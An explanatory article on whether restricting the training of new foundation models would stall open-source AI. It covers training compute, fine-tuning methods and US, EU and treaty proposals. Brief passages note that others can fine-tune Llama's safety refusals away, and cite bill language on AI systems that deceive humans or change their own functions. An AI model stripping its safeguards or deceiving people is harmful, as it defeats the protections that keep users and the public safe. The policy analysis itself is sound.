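# Would restricting the training of new foundation models halt open-source AI progress?

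## What is a base model, and what can people do with weights already published?

Open-source AI is the work that researchers, companies and hobbyists do with AI models whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model, study it and change it. Most of this work starts from a base model, the product of a large first training run on general data. Such runs are expensive and few organisations attempt them, which is one reason proposals to regulate AI often target them. A restriction on new runs would not remove the weights already published, which are stored on servers and hard drives around the world. Whether open-source AI would then stall depends largely on how much of a model's quality comes from the first run and how much people can add later.

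### How developers make a language model

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) describes how a model is trained. A program first fills the model with random weights. It then passes text, converted to numbers, through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been closer. The program repeats this loop an enormous number of times. Predicting text well requires grammar, facts and a fair amount of what looks like reasoning, so the weights come to encode all of these.

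Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Howard prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012. A program of fewer than 300 lines multiplies the weights with the user's input to produce an answer. The file does not include the training text or the training recipe.

Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight). The first stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers and computer code. The team then trained the models on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Finally, they used 50 or 100 billion tokens that included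 many long documents, after which the model could take in about 65,000 tokens at once. The result was the base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training turns a base model into something people want to use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. From one base, the Olmo team produced a "Think" version that reasons at length before it answers, an "Instruct" version for quick conversation, and "RL-Zero" versions that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares all three lines at the 7-billion-parameter size. Researchers can do this only when a developer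 publishes the base as well as the finished models. When someone uses a model, its weights stay fixed, and the program only uses them to generate text one token at a time.

### What the first run costs

A rule of thumb gives the training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To make a prediction, a model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the correction to the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six. In models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count.

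The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, which required about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5.93 × 10¹²) FLOP, or about 2.5 × 10²³. Ettinger and colleagues report that each GPU, the type of chip used for this work, processed 7,700 tokens per second. At that speed, pretraining takes about 214,000 GPU-hours, or 24 years on a single chip.

Regulators estimate training compute in much the same way. The European Commission (2025) lists an architecture-based and a hardware-based approach in its guidelines for general-purpose models. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, one of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters, was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the rule of thumb.

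Howard's 2024 statement that the base model generally takes more than 99% of the computation is now only partly right. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports about 1.12 million GPU-hours for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base. Post-training the Instruct version took only 7,100 more, in line with Howard's figure, but the Think version took about 97,000, close to 8% of its total. The base figure includes a fine-tuning stage that both versions share, so post-training's true share is a little higher.

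These figures also cover only the final runs. Morrison and colleagues found that for every GPU-hour in the final run of a post-training stage, the team spent at least ten on experiments and failed attempts. For pretraining, the ratio was roughly two to one. Improving an old base by reinforcement learning is therefore likely to take far more compute than the final run alone. It still takes much less than starting over, but the gap is narrower than it is when only final runs are compared.

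### Ways to change a model that already exists

Fine-tuning runs the same training loop from existing weights instead of random ones, usually on a small set of examples. It can take very little compute. Howard describes Dolphin, a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B, which took about 0.03% of the original's training time and gave entirely different answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang. Low-rank adapters need even less compute. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify them, often on a single GPU.

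Reinforcement learning needs more hardware because the model must generate many attempts. People outside the original laboratory can still do it when the starting weights are public. *WildTrace* (2026) reports new runs of all three post-training stages from the published 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, with the preference stage using just eight GPUs.

Continued pretraining trains a base model on large amounts of additional text, for instance in a language or profession that its original training covered thinly. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Merging combines the weights of related models, in the simplest case by averaging them, with little or no further training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, so the model takes less memory but may lose accuracy.

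A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and build software around the model. This software can let the model use a calculator or a web browser, or it can retrieve relevant documents and add them to the question. It can also use more computation on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by sampling several attempts and choosing among them.

People can apply these methods one after another, each time starting from the previous result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Of its eighteen direct offspring, thirteen were quantized copies, which made the model easier to run but did not teach it anything, and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had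 descendants of their own. The trees rely on what uploaders declared, so some relatives are surely missing.

### What calls for a new first run

Other improvements are made during pretraining itself. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates across trillions of tokens, extracted text from a large new collection of academic papers and repeated their best documents more often. Finding a better data mixture doesn't improve an old model unless somebody trains it on that mixture, which at full scale amounts to pretraining again. Architectural improvements are also hard to add later, because weights learned under one design can't simply be reused in another. Olmo 3, for example, restricts each token's attention to a window of 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs. Size is the clearest case, because developers normally fix the number of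 parameters before training begins.

None of these limits is absolute. The two later training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base, which improved its mathematics and enabled it to read long documents, used 150 billion tokens, about 2.5% of the pretraining total. A well-equipped group could do something similar with someone else's old base model. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the developers of that image generator made version 1.5 by training the weights of version 1.2 for another 595,000 steps. For a later variant that fills in missing parts of pictures, they added five input channels to the finished network, set the new weights to zero and continued training. So people can enlarge an old model and even alter its structure a little. With enough extra training, it becomes hard to say whether the result is a derivative or a new base model, and a law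 that treats the two differently has to define the boundary between them.

Distillation can transfer abilities from a newer model to older weights, but only while someone, perhaps a closed lab, is still training better teacher models.

### Open weights and open source

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who has helped build the Olmo models, distinguishes open-weight from open-source models, two categories the press often conflates. An open-weight model, such as those from DeepSeek or Qwen, has trained weights that anyone may download and run. An open-source model, such as Olmo, also comes with its training data and code, so that others can replicate it. Some releases fall in between, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much of their data but not all of it. Most people who talk about open-source AI mean everything built on open weights, whether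 or not the data is available, and a halt to new base models would affect that whole field. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that in 2025 open-weight models without disclosed data overtook truly open-source models in downloads for the first time.

The stricter standard matters for two practical reasons. First, some open-weight releases include only the post-trained model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba never released the base of Qwen 3 32B, so anyone who builds on that model also inherits Alibaba's post-training. Second, if the training data are secret, outsiders can't rule out that the model saw the test questions during training. Ettinger and colleagues point to work in which meaningless rewards appeared to improve a model as much as real ones, probably because it had already seen the test questions. Claims about how much post-training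 can improve an old base model are therefore easier to trust when the data are public.

### What it takes for weights to stay available

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a good test because the company that published it tried to withdraw it. The model, released in 2022, became one of the most widely used image generators. On 29 August 2024, Runway deleted it from Hugging Face. Stanford researchers had found links to child abuse images in a dataset used to train such models, and one of the researchers had called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce such material. Runway spoke only of a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

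The weights remained available after the deletion. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* (2024) shows that one user duplicated another user's existing copy on the day of the removal. Within about ten days, a Hugging Face community group for "legacy deprecated" Stable Diffusion models uploaded what became the main replacement. Comfy Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file whose hash, a digital fingerprint, matches that of Runway's original. However, software that pointed to the old address could no longer find the model, and aki0327, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, could not download it for a fine-tuning project until another user supplied the new address.

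Copies were therefore enough in this case, but it helped that Hugging Face was willing to host them. The company could have decided otherwise. In an earlier dispute over who had the right to publish the model, it reserved the option of disabling the repository, according to *Legal issue(s)*, a thread on the model's page. Files on private disks would survive such a decision, but newcomers would have more trouble finding them and more reason to doubt that they were genuine.

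Stable Diffusion's licence also helped, because it lets people copy and modify the model subject to limits on use. Other models have looser or stricter terms. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Qwen the Apache 2.0 licence, both of which allow modification, resale and redistribution. Lambert lists custom licences that require companies above a certain revenue to get a separate agreement, or that forbid certain uses. Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models allowed the company to restrict use remotely. Courts have tested few of these conditions, and Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives sometimes carry a looser licence than their parent's terms would suggest. Public law could restrict both hosting and modification more tightly than any licence.

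People also need enough memory to run published weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is small. Comfy Org lists the file at 4.27 gigabytes, or 2.13 in a version that stores each number at half the precision. A language model with 32 billion parameters takes about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 16 after quantization to 4 bits. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the larger open models, takes about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. Even if its weights remain public, most individuals can't run them, let alone retrain them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 survived after its owner withdrew it, but it is a small and popular image model and no court stepped in, so its survival is weak evidence about what would happen to a very large model under a legal ban.

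### Three meanings of progress

Comfy Org describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as "several major generational upgrades behind", but it is still widely downloaded. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking of the most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025, its main re-upload took 2.4% of downloads and an archive copy another 1.1%. Both counted as new because of their upload dates, although the weights came from 2022. Many people were still using a long outdated model, so ranking models by downloads would give quite different results from ranking them by ability.

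Progress can mean higher capability, where open models do things that no open model could do before. It can mean greater efficiency, where people get the same result with less money, memory or time. Or it can mean wider use, where open models reach more people, languages and lines of work. These often happen together, but one can happen without the others. Quantization makes a model more efficient to run but usually adds nothing to its ability. Reinforcement learning made the Olmo Think models better at hard problems but also much wordier, with attempts during training averaging more than 10,000 tokens, so each answer takes more computation. A hospital that installs a five-year-old model on its own machines widens the use of open-source AI even if the model is no more capable than when it was released.

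## What would a restriction on training forbid?

California and the European Union regulate large training runs but don't forbid them. Developers above certain sizes have to publish documents, assess risks and report accidents, but they can then train what they like. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 go much further, and some would impose a worldwide halt. Most would still let people fine-tune models they have already downloaded. A few would limit how much further training anyone could do, or would gradually remove the hardware needed to do it.

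None of the main proposals is a total ban on new base models, though that would be the simplest restriction to describe. Even the strictest bill before Congress would not pause all AI systems, its co-sponsor Greg Casar told reporters, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A total ban would also have to define "new". If it covered only training that starts from random weights, fine-tuning and continued pretraining of any length would remain lawful. A ban on all large-scale training on general text would also cover the bigger derivative projects, but not small fine-tunes.

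Lawmakers have mostly avoided this problem by setting thresholds for training compute, measured in operations. Such a threshold is easy to state, but it leaves open whether a derivative model's total includes the compute used to train the original. A fine-tune that costs a few hundred dollars uses very little compute itself, but the total is enormous if the law adds the original training run.

### Duties that begin at 10²⁶ operations

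California's SB 1047 would have regulated any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The legislature passed it in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it matters now mainly as a model for later legislation. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused mass casualties or comparable damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply.

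A fine-tune of a covered model became a covered model itself only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, in which case whoever did it took on the developer's duties. Ordinary fine-tuning fell below that level, so it was lawful and almost free of obligations. The original developer remained responsible for taking care over what these smaller fine-tunes might do, so a company deciding whether to publish its weights would have had to consider how strangers might later modify them.

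SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ and dropped the separate one for fine-tuning. It requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for companies with large revenues, but no one needs a licence to train. These duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train a model. The definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, add the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning into one total. On the most natural reading, a hobbyist who fine-tunes a very large open model has no duties under the law, even if the model's total is above the threshold, because the hobbyist has used only a small fraction of that computing power.

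The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would turn much of this into federal law and displace the corresponding parts of SB 53 and of similar laws in New York and Illinois. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes for a hearing there in November.

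The bill also adds later training to the original run. Suppose a laboratory publishes a base model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, and another company adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model stands at 1.1 × 10²⁶ and counts as a frontier model. The second company, which did less than a fifth of that training, would probably not be a frontier developer under California's SB 53. The federal bill is a little less clear, because it counts later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" without specifying whether the preceding model has to be the developer's own. Very few derivative projects are anywhere near this size, but a well-funded open-source laboratory could run into this problem.

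For everyone else the bill's tiers settle the matter. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists them:

- Any frontier developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model before or when deploying it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit.
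- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures continuously.

The introduced bill's lowest tier depends on compute alone, so it would cover a non-profit that trained a very large open model. An earlier discussion draft also had a revenue test for frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That test might have exempted the non-profit. A group that fine-tunes a published 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs is far below every tier.

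In the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi relays an early reading that the bill doesn't kill open source but lets the regulator move the thresholds. The bill's text allows the regulator only to raise them, which would release models from the rules. Congress would have to amend the law to cover smaller models.

One power in the bill comes close to a ban. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Such an order could stop a company from training or publishing a particular model, but it is not aimed at people who have already downloaded the weights.

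An earlier Senate proposal is closer to licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a mandatory federal evaluation programme for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the covered systems, but Congress would have to approve it. The programme would not cover fine-tuning a smaller model, and anyone willing to go through the evaluation could still train a new base model.

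### When a modifier becomes a provider

European law deals with derivative models more directly. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose AI if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties on testing and security begin at 10²⁵ operations, which Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* gives as the EU's threshold for frontier models.

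Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Their duties are then limited to the modification; for example, they must document the additional training data. Continued pretraining normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so it crosses the threshold roughly when the new training tokens exceed a third of the original ones. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, that is about two trillion tokens. Even the post-training of the larger Olmo 3 Think model used far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the threshold.

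Because the threshold is relative, a run of 10²³ operations would make an outside group the provider of a new model if the group applied it to the smaller Olmo 3, where it is about 40% of the original compute, but not if the base model had taken ten times as much compute to train. If the modifier neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is above the higher threshold. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore subject people who modify its models to a lower threshold.

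Fine-tuning is lawful both below and above the European threshold, but developers who cross it must complete paperwork. Providers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of it, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

### Pauses and compute caps

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop some training by permanently banning superintelligence and temporarily pausing work on advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 (Sen. Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced the full text on 23 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced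 systems as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies building or selling such systems would then need a charter from the department.

Whether the pause would cover fine-tuning depends on whether the compute from the original training run counts towards the derivative's total. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no rule for derivatives. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the rule of thumb. If the original run counts, as it does in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, then training even a small adapter for that model could be work on an advanced system, which the bill would pause.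 If only new compute counts, the same adapter is far below the threshold. The difference hardly matters for open models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, because a small fine-tune won't push them over the threshold.

The bill also contains tests based on what a system can do. In the 3 September summary, superintelligence included a system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That wording was a particular danger to open weights, which anyone can modify. The sponsors' 23 September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a narrower ban. It drops the phrase about modification, and a system now counts as superintelligence only if it exceeds human performance in most domains or can destroy or disempower humanity.

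Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", Roll Call reports, such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to change their own functions. Cheap fine-tuning can add or uncover abilities, so a derivative model could in principle fall under this ban however little compute its maker used. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

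Other proposals would cap training compute by international agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent frontier runs above agreed thresholds through controls on chips, computing clusters and supply chains. Fine-tuning below the threshold would continue. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives a worked example that would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, require registration of runs above 10²⁵, and separately cap the running of a model at 10²⁰ operations per second.

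The cap is stricter on distillation than its headline number suggests, because the count for a distilled model includes the training of the larger "teacher" model that supplied the data. A small open model that took 10²³ operations to train would be over the cap if its teacher had taken 2 × 10²⁷. People could still fine-tune old weights on human-written text or on the outputs of teachers under the cap, but they could not use distillation to transfer the abilities of a model over the cap to a small one.

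The tightest limits on derivative work are in a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training runs above 10²³. Post-training needs its own limit if existing models stay in use, because it can improve them with much less compute than it takes to train a new base model. The post-training limit is still well above what most fine-tuning uses. It would allow a model with 7 billion parameters to be trained on about 2.4 trillion more tokens.

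The draft would also forbid some research into more capable or more efficient AI methods, including research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Open-source developers could keep fine-tuning with existing methods but might not be allowed to look for much better ones. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used data-centre GPUs, would have to be in a monitored facility. A small team below that limit could train adapters without moving its machines to one.

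### Limits on publishing weights

A government could also restrict publication instead of training. Developers could then lawfully fine-tune weights that are already public and train new base models without releasing them, but the supply of new open base models could end as completely as under a training ban.

None of the American bills described so far prohibits publication outright. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, "deploying" a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying. Releasing a frontier model's weights can be a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer would then have to publish a report by the time of the release. The bill also requires companies to protect their "nonpublic" weights from theft, which implies that other weights may be public.

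The AI Kill Switch Act, which representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, shows how a rule on another subject could restrict publication. It would require certain companies to be able to shut a model down or cut off customers in a crisis. Nobody can do that to weights that other people have downloaded. Zvi concludes that the bill exempts open-weight models, partly because it applies only to hosted ones. If Congress later removed that exemption, developers of large open models would have to stop publishing them to comply.

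A strict limit on publication could also cover derivative work, because uploading a fine-tuned model publishes weights too. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such an upload counts as a new release. If it does, people could still fine-tune models in private, but they could not easily build on one another's results the way developers did with IBM's Granite 3.1.

### The hardwired pause and other limits on hardware

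Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different kind of restriction in Mint in October 2026. Their "hardwired pause" would stop the production of AI chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make chips that run approved models quickly but are impractical for training new ones. Once there were enough of these, governments would phase out the older chips. The professors believe such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

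The proposal relies on bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. The professors accept that inspectors might never detect someone training a small model on one computer. They are concerned with fleets of hundreds of thousands of chips, which anyone evading the restriction would have to run for months or years to go well beyond current frontier models.

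Inference-only chips would also hinder fine-tuning, though it is not the target, because they are meant to be bad at calculating the weight corrections it requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that people could probably repurpose some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, so future ones would need designs that make training particularly inefficient. It estimates that such chips are one to four years away. Small-scale fine-tuning, such as training adapters, would still be feasible if the new chips only made enormous runs uneconomic. If they made training nearly impossible, fine-tuning would end as the old chips disappeared, even if no law mentioned it.

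The most extreme version builds an approved model's weights permanently into the chip. A fully fine-tuned derivative has different weights, so it could not run on that hardware, although designers could leave room for a small adapter. Somebody would also have to approve each model, which would be difficult for the thousands of variants that individuals upload. The professors would allow training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research, and some open-source projects might get access to them. Their essay does not mention the graphics cards in gaming computers, on which many hobbyists train adapters. Exempting these cards from the phase-out would preserve a lot of small-scale work.

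Limits on data-centre construction are much milder. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards on AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Computing power might become scarcer and more expensive under the bill, but fine-tuning on existing machines would still be lawful.

### Three training runs under each rule

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, makes a convenient test because its developer disclosed the necessary figures. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the three runs to compare are:

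- **A new base model of this size:** 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- **Continued pretraining on 840 billion tokens:** 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (840 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek used almost exactly this many tokens to extend the V3 base into V3.1.
- **A small adapter:** about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, enough for some 22 million tokens. The true cost is a little lower, because the program doesn't have to work out corrections for the frozen weights.

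The continued pretraining takes 5.7% of the original run's compute, and the adapter takes less than 1/500,000 of it. In the table's scenario, an outside group does the two smaller runs, starting from the published V3 weights.

| Rule | New base model | Continued pretraining | Small adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban on new base models | Forbidden | Depends on the definition of "new" | Lawful |
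| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| EU rules | Lawful, with a provider's duties | Lawful, no new provider | Lawful, no new provider |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Below the compute line for the pause | Below the compute line for the pause | Below the compute line for the pause |
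| *Keep the Future Human* example | Below the cap | Below the cap | Below the cap |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Forbidden | Forbidden if it counts as post-training | Lawful |
| Limit on publishing weights | Lawful to train, perhaps not to publish | Lawful to train, perhaps not to publish | Lawful to train, perhaps not to publish |
| Hardwired pause, after the phase-out | Impractical outside a preserve | Impractical outside a preserve | Depends on the chips that remain |

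Adding the original compute to that of the derivatives changes none of the American results. All three runs together come to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the Sanders and Casar threshold and 3.5% of the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Even the Sanders and Casar bill, the toughest in Congress, would let an American laboratory train a new model the size of DeepSeek-V3 from scratch if only its compute threshold applied. However, the bill's capability tests could still apply at any level of compute.

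Continued pretraining is the hard case, because its legality under the draft treaty depends on whether it counts as post-training or ordinary training. If an outside group repeated the continued pretraining that DeepSeek used to make V3.1, the run would take about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. That is nearly twice the treaty's limit of 10²³ for post-training, but less than a fifth of its limit of 10²⁴ for ordinary training. For a model of this size, the post-training limit would allow about 450 billion tokens, a little over half of what DeepSeek used. Under the European rules, the group would not become a provider, because the run is well under a third of the original model's compute. If DeepSeek had disclosed too little for anyone to estimate that compute, the threshold would instead be a third of 10²³, and the run would far exceed it, making the group a provider.

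Nearly every rule in the table would allow training adapters. The exceptions are the rules on publication and hardware, which apply almost regardless of the amount of training. The Sanders and Casar bill would also restrict adapters for a larger starting model, such as Llama 3.1 405B in the earlier example, if the original training run counts.

### Proposals against Chinese weights

All of these classifications hold only if the group may lawfully have DeepSeek-V3. Zvi reports that in July 2026 the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, and he links this to the strength of recent Chinese releases such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Supporters of open models published a letter in response. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also met with several laboratories to discuss how American open-source models could catch up.

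Such a ban could be narrow or broad. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from 2025, would keep federal agencies from using AI made in China and a few other countries, but companies and hobbyists could still fine-tune it. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have gone much further by prohibiting imports of AI technology developed in China. Under such a rule, downloading the weights could be an offence, and American websites might have to remove them. Copies on private disks would survive, but sharing them could be illegal, unlike sharing the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that remained after Runway withdrew it.

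Any ban by country of origin would also have to specify which derived models it covers. An American company's fine-tune of Qwen consists mostly of Alibaba's weights, and a merged model may combine Chinese and American models. Distilled models are even harder to classify, because a model can have entirely American weights and still have been trained on a Chinese model's answers. A broad ban would take away models people already use, and the work built on them, without limiting new training in the United States.

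## Why do some expect open-source AI to freeze, and others expect it to go on?

Most proposed restrictions would still let people fine-tune existing weights, but there is disagreement about how much progress that would allow. Some think open-source AI would stay roughly where it was when the last good base model came out, while others think work on existing weights would keep improving it for years. Both views took shape during the fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 and returned in 2026, when politicians and AI companies began to discuss much stricter limits. Hardly anyone sets out either argument in full, and different writers supply different premises, often while arguing about something else.

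### The freeze argument

1. Pretraining turns a language model into what Howard calls a "general purpose computation device", and later training mostly directs that ability. (Empirical.)
2. Volunteers, universities and small firms cannot pay for a large pretraining run. (Empirical.)
3. Smaller companies therefore "often rely on open-source models created by larger companies", according to the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. (Empirical.)
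4. Legal duties and liability lead those larger companies to keep their weights private. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Ng predicts that some "will simply refrain from releasing cutting-edge AI products". (Empirical, but a forecast that depends on the law.)
5. Nobody beyond the law's reach takes their place. (Empirical, and usually unstated.)

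If all of this holds, the best weights already published set a ceiling that open-source developers can approach but not pass.

Howard's figure for pretraining's share of the compute isn't enough to settle the claim about pretraining, because a stage that uses 1% of the compute could still supply much of what makes a model useful. Testing the claim requires comparing the same model before and after post-training.

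The claim about cost holds for volunteers, but less clearly for everyone else. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) put the price of training a powerful model at about $100 million. He noted that even the smallest company in the Fortune Global 2000 had $7 billion in annual revenue, and that most governments could also find the money. Far more organisations could afford to train a base model than have ever published one, so whether open-source progress would continue under a restriction depends largely on why the others haven't.

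Dependence on a few releases is easier to show. By the time of its statement, the AI Alliance could cite more than 600 derivatives of Llama 3 on Hugging Face, all of which depended on Meta's decision to release the model. But the companies that matter most are no longer American. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. In June 2024, Howard already considered two Chinese models generally stronger than Llama 3. California might have deterred Meta from releasing models, but it had much less power over Alibaba or DeepSeek.

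### Why critics thought SB 1047 would deter releases

SB 1047 did not ban publishing weights, but it required developers to be able to shut their models down. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that includes IBM and Meta, objected most to this requirement. It read the bill as also covering every derivative, which developers would be unable to shut down once other people had downloaded the weights.

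The Alliance was commenting on an early draft. By August 2024, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training run and any copies or derivatives "controlled by a developer", as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024). The objection fails under that wording because it exempts copies outside the developer's control. Mowshowitz was uneasy about this exemption because nobody could switch off those copies in an emergency.

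The duty of care over derivatives was a more serious problem for open developers. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse to help with cyberattacks or bombs, but it probably can't stop others from fine-tuning those refusals away. If the law held Meta responsible for the result, its only safe option might be to keep the weights private, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. In *Blenders versus bombs*, Ng compares a model to an electric motor, because nobody knows how to build a motor that people can't use for harm.

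Mowshowitz replied that the developer would be liable only if its own lack of reasonable care had caused or materially enabled the harm, and not if the culprit could have done the same damage with other tools. He agrees with the critics that the law could prevent some releases, but he thinks this would happen only rarely, when a model gives people dangerous new abilities and its developer can't make it reasonably safe to publish. He accepts that the weights might then stay private and that startups and academics would lose the use of them, and he thinks this would be right. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," Understanding AI quotes him as saying.

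Ng worried more about uncertainty than about any single duty. The draft bill he read required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and it let a new state body change how much fine-tuning would bring a model under its oversight. A jury might decide years later, after opinion had shifted, that a developer's honest precautions had been unreasonable. He expected the bill to "paralyze many teams", and thought it would shut out open-source contributors who had no revenue to pay for lawyers and auditors.

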